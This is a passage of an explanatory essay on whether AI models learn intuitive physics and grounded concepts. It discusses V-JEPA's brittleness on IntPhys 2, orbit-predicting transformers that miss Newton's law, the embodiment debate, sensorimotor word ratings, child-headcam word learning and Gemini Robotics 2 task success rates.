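V-JEPA's score fell from near-perfect on the original test to almost chance on IntPhys 2. People got between 70% and 88% of pairs right on the original test, depending on the principle, according to figures cited by Garrido and colleagues. The procedures differed, and each human answer on IntPhys 2 was the majority vote of three people, but nothing suggests that people found the new scenes harder. So V-JEPA's knowledge was brittle in the sense used here.

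One possible reason the networks did badly is limited memory. The videos last about ten seconds, and a network that retains no information about a ball can't predict its return, even if it has learned that hidden objects persist. Visual clutter is a less likely explanation, because V-JEPA scored only 52% on the easy scenes, which contain colorful shapes in simple settings. Moving cameras can't be the whole reason, since the networks also did badly when the camera stayed still.

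Differences that people would hardly notice, such as drifting clouds or compression, could also change a vision-language model's answer. Bordes and colleagues found this by generating three versions of some videos.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of video would help. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In their test, V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than 3,600 times as much video, scored 52%, and the network trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

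This is good evidence that more video of the usual kind isn't enough for these networks. It is much weaker evidence about whether a child's view helps, because when every network scores near chance, the test can't show which training was better. Su and colleagues also point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the cameras recorded nothing about the children's own actions.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the 2026 Pong study showed that some networks lose track of a ball even in a very simple game.

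### Good predictions without Newton's law

V-JEPA's results raise the wider question of what a network has learned when it predicts accurately. Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither.

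Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs:

1. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun, and trained the network to predict each next position.
2. They checked its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen. These were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.
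3. They trained it further to give the force on a planet, using examples of the correct force.
4. They had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers.

The right formula is Newton's law of gravitation:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases, the program recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

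The network predicted orbits very well but failed at a closely related task. This is a counterexample to the strongest form of Sutskever's argument that a network must learn about whatever produced its data to predict that data well.

A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks may instead learn the information their original task requires. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, a network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal next moves on its reconstructed board were still correct.

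Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other moments, and mostly did badly. Newton's law was surely in their training text, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. As with the car wash question, a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it.

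### A little structure changes what the network learns

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighboring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and it never formed an accurate map of space. Without such a map, it could hardly calculate the distance between two bodies, which Newton's law requires.

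Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use, and checked how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity:

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |
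| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network behaved more like Kepler and fitted a curve. With only two positions, it had to work out the force. A standard approximation shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To get the rest right, the network needs the acceleration, which depends on the force.

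The network with the longer history predicted more accurately over many steps, even though it represented the force less well. A lower prediction error therefore does not always mean that a network is closer to the underlying law. Surprise tests also measure prediction error, so they call for caution too. V-JEPA may have learned that balls usually reappear from behind screens without representing a ball as a lasting object.

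Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass, so the network didn't have to learn how force depends on mass. They looked for a representation of the force inside the network, but didn't repeat the test of training it on new tasks. They suspect a network that represents forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they haven't shown this.

Infants don't know the law of gravitation, so neither study tests core knowledge directly. But Liu and colleagues show there are options between building in objects and building in nothing. Their network received only the assumptions that nearby points are related and that the immediate past is enough to predict what happens next. These assumptions resemble the schema network's restriction of its rules to nearby items, but are much more general.

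### How much had to be built in?

Without built-in objects, V-JEPA learned that objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape, at least well enough for simple scenes. It needed as little as 128 hours of video, repeated many times. It didn't reliably learn solidity or collision, and what it did learn helped little in the longer, more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2.

These results are evidence against the claim that designers must build in knowledge of objects, but they don't settle whether Mitchell's explanation of brittleness is right. A network that had learned to understand objects as an infant does should have done better on IntPhys 2, unless its short memory caused its poor performance.

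Nobody has shown that built-in objects would have helped there either, because PLATO's tests were simple and came with perfect masks. Researchers could train two versions of V-JEPA on the same video, one with built-in objects and one without, and give both enough memory for a ten-second scene. If only the version with objects did well on IntPhys 2, that would be a good case for building them in. If both did well, the main problem would have been memory.

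## Whether a body is needed

V-JEPA learned from video alone that hidden objects persist, but it learned little about solidity and collisions, perhaps because it never handled anything. Some psychologists and AI researchers go much further and argue that humanlike concepts depend on having a body. If they are right, the models in most of these cases could not have acquired common sense from any amount of text, pictures or video.

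### The embodiment argument

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell lists the belief that intelligence is "all in the brain" as one of AI's four mistaken assumptions. She traces it to psychologists of the mid-twentieth century who compared the mind to a computer and treated the body as little more than a device for input and output. Two founders of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proposed that manipulating symbols is enough for a machine to have general intelligence. Researchers who later switched from symbols to neural networks still left out the body. Mitchell compares their networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data passively and never acts on the world.

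Her case against this view is that human concepts are grounded, meaning they depend on perception, action and emotion. The brain regions that control thinking are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement. Abstract ideas often borrow from physical ones, as when people talk about grasping a point or feeling close to a friend. She adds that emotions and social life, which AI researchers tend to treat as separate from intelligence, help make it possible.

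All this evidence comes from people. Human brains evolved in bodies, so it would be surprising if human thinking made no use of the body, but a machine with a different history might form useful concepts in another way. The argument that a body is needed is also hard to reconcile with the core-knowledge explanation. Newborns can perceive the complete shape of a partly hidden moving object long before they can pick one up. If Spelke is right that such knowledge is present at birth, children don't get it by handling things, and machines might not have to either.

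Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 that she was agnostic about whether a body is needed, though she said having one "certainly makes learning more efficient". In *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, Nordell (2025) quotes her as saying that the body is very important to human intelligence, because brains evolved to control bodies. She wasn't sure how a machine could learn moral concepts such as harm and fairness without acting in the world: "It might be possible, but I don't think we know yet."

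Her June essay in The Yale Review sounds less neutral, because it gives people's bodies as part of the reason training on language alone won't be enough. The two statements are compatible, because a machine could learn from images and video as well as language and still have no body. But she also mentions curiosity, a sense of self and caring about consequences, so it is hard to tell how much weight she gives to the body itself.

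Mitchell's remarks touch on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that humanlike intelligence requires a body. The second is that a body helps, for example by making learning faster. The third is that a machine without a body can learn what it needs to know from sensory data, such as images and video. If the third claim is true, a body isn't necessary, though it might still help.

### Rating flowers without smelling them

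If some knowledge requires a body, models without one should do worst on the aspects of words that people connect with the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 English words that people had already rated for two published collections. Some ratings were of general impressions, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Others were of how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, such as a flower through smell, or by moving each of five parts of the body.

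The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with one another.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which a model matched people |
|---|---|
| General impressions | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, and their biggest gains over the text-only models tended to be on ratings closely related to sight. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with people's ratings on sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the use of feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

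This supports the claim that sensory data helps even without a body, but OpenAI and Google disclosed little about how their models differed, so the images may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-4 also matched people's ratings for taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far off. People's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their sight ratings, so images probably don't explain that gain.

A model can learn to give humanlike sensorimotor ratings without new images. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on a separate set. They measured whether words that people rated alike also got similar ratings from the model. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so some of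 what the model learned carried over between languages.

Other results suggest that the model's learning was narrow. When the researchers trained a version on questions and answers about sensory experience, it improved much less at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven features it did no better than before. The ratings used in training also came from people who have bodies, so the model was learning from the results of bodily experience, which is different from learning about the world without any.

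Mitchell's argument also covers abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what comes to mind for several hundred abstract words, as psychologists had asked people. They sorted the answers into kinds such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association. Compared with people, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer answers about emotions and other inner states.

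The researchers also checked whether the same words prompted the same kinds of answer in models and people. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, and larger models did not reliably do better.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, color, movement and so on. The best correlation was then about 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. So the models had much of the information, but when they answered freely they didn't use it as people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly on the car wash question, which it usually got right only after describing the situation and its task.

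The lack of a body may not fully explain this gap. Models trained only to predict text gave somewhat more humanlike answers than versions trained further as assistants, so the later training seems partly responsible. An unusual association also isn't a mistake, since a model might connect "justice" with courts where a person would mention anger, and still use the word correctly. To link such differences to brittleness, researchers would have to show that performance drops the most in the models with the least humanlike associations when someone alters a task.

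### Words from a child's camera

A camera on a child's head records much of what the child sees and hears, but a network that learns from the recordings can't move, touch anything or ask a question. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on 61 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. DARPA's common-sense program, which had planned to build an artificial infant, helped pay for the work.

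1. One part of the network turns a frame of the video into a list of numbers. Another part does the same for the words someone was speaking at that moment.
2. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the two lists become more alike if the frame and the words occurred together, and less alike if they didn't.
3. To test a word such as "ball", the researchers give the network four pictures. It picks the picture whose list is most similar to the list for the word.

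Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers tested 22 words on frames from the child's own video and 64 words on new pictures of single objects against a white background:

| Network | Child's video | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with the words matched to the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

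The network had clearly learned which words go with which things, since it did little better than chance when the researchers mismatched the words and frames. On the child's own video, it came close to CLIP. Its score on the new pictures was much lower, partly because they included rarer words such as "pizza" and "kayak", which each came up only three times in training. But the network was probably brittle as well. Psychologists test infants with similar pictures, so a white background shouldn't trouble a child.

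One of the network's errors was to connect the word "hand" with sand, because people in the recordings mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing with sand. A child can move her own hands and hear what people call them, which is a small point in favor of having a body.

The child's body also influenced the recordings, because the child chose where to look and what to pick up. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the network benefited from this. Their success therefore shows that a machine without a body can learn words from sensory data that a child's body helped to produce.

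Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake extended the work to three children and seven times as much training data in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025). A much larger study, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Some of its networks had a vision component trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and others had one trained only on the children's video. The best network with the internet-trained component got 81.6% right on 60 common objects. Those with the video-trained component beat chance but scored far lower.

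Sensory data was therefore enough to teach a machine many nouns, but the best results depended on far more images than any child sees. Seeing 1.7 billion images at one per second of waking life would take more than a century. Frank and colleagues conclude that learning words from such video requires good vision first, which children might learn or partly inherit through evolution. They also mention an older idea that children need to know that words name whole objects. That idea fits the core-knowledge explanation at least as well as the embodiment argument, because Spelke's object system picks out whole objects.

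Other people matter too. The speech referred to something visible in only about one frame in ten, and a network trained on those frames alone scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all the frames. Toddlers are good at working out what a speaker is referring to, and those who are more sensitive to social cues tend to learn words faster. We would expect this if, as Mitchell believes, human intelligence depends heavily on living among other people.

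### Does a body make learning faster?

Mitchell told Nordell that machines train on about 5,000 times as many words as a child encounters by the age of ten. She mentioned the hypothesis that acting on the world makes children efficient learners. A baby who drops Cheerios from a high chair learns how things fall and how adults react. But children also have people who talk to them, a drive to learn and perhaps some inborn knowledge, so comparing them with machines doesn't isolate the effect of having a body.

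Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year. By that measure, one-year-olds have had more experience than the networks, yet they recognize few of the 40 test words on which the researchers could compare the two. Children then improve much faster in their second year than the networks do with more data.

Children have bodies from the start, so having one doesn't explain why their word learning speeds up so late, although what they can do with their bodies changes a lot in that time. Frank and colleagues suggest improvements in memory, attention, vision and social understanding as possible causes. They also point out that connecting words with sights wasn't enough to make their networks speed up in the same way.

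A better test of Mitchell's claim about efficiency would use two identical networks in a simulated house. One would control a body, and the other would receive a recording of everything the first one sensed and did. Both would have the same data, but only the first could select its actions. If it learned faster, or performed better after the researchers rearranged the house, the ability to act would be a good explanation for the difference.

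### Robots in 2026

In 2021 Mitchell wrote that robots' physical interactions with the world, and the feedback they got from those interactions, were "quite limited". AI models have since gained much more control over robots' bodies. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's earlier models mostly moved a robot's upper body, but Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can make a humanoid walk, crouch and balance while it handles objects.

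Gemini Robotics 2 had uneven results. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for a humanoid called Apollo:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
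| Using a dustpan | 32% |

Most adults would find all of these easy, so the low scores are a good example of Moravec's paradox. But they don't necessarily reveal missing knowledge, because a robot could represent the task correctly and still fail to carry it out, like the baby who knows where the toy is but can't coordinate a search. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, and DeepMind acknowledges that manipulation with several fingers remains difficult. For these finger tasks, Apollo used a hand with five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026).

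Success rates like these also don't measure brittleness. Picking something up from the floor is a different movement from taking it off a shelf, so the lower score doesn't reflect a trivial change. Even a very high score could hide brittleness. On a production line, where little changes, a robot could succeed almost every time while relying on details that never vary, just as the Breakout agent relied on the height of the paddle.

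An altered-task test would keep the robot and the job the same but change the lighting, turn a box around, substitute a similar part or reword the instruction. Researchers could also learn about the cause of a failure by making one change at a time. If the score dropped under new lighting, the problem would likely be perception, while a drop after a reworded instruction would suggest a problem with language.

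### What robots inherit from text and images

The models that control robots seem to get much of their ability from training on text and images. The Next Web describes Gemini Robotics 2 as the same kind of model that writes emails, and reports that it can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. If so, most of its information about objects and instructions can't have come from that body, though some could have come from training on other robots.

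A stricter test would put a general-purpose language model in control of a simulated humanoid without first training it on robots. If the model could complete everyday tasks, that would count against the claim that a machine needs a body before it can deal with physical tasks. A body might still help, and researchers could check by comparing the model with a similar one that had also been trained on robots.

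Training on robot data might still make models less brittle in general, but a robot's success at picking things up from a shelf isn't evidence of that. Evidence would have to come from problems unlike those in the robot data. For example, if training a model on robot data made it better at the stories about transparent bags, physical experience would have taught it something it could use elsewhere.

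A robot that learns from text and images probably learns some errors too. A model that recommends walking to the car wash could make the same mistake while controlling a robot, but the robot would arrive without the car, and its cameras would provide evidence of the mistake. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that uses video to detect failures as they happen during a task. Such a system can recover from a mistake that a chatbot would never discover, but it will repeat the mistake unless it also learns from the failure.
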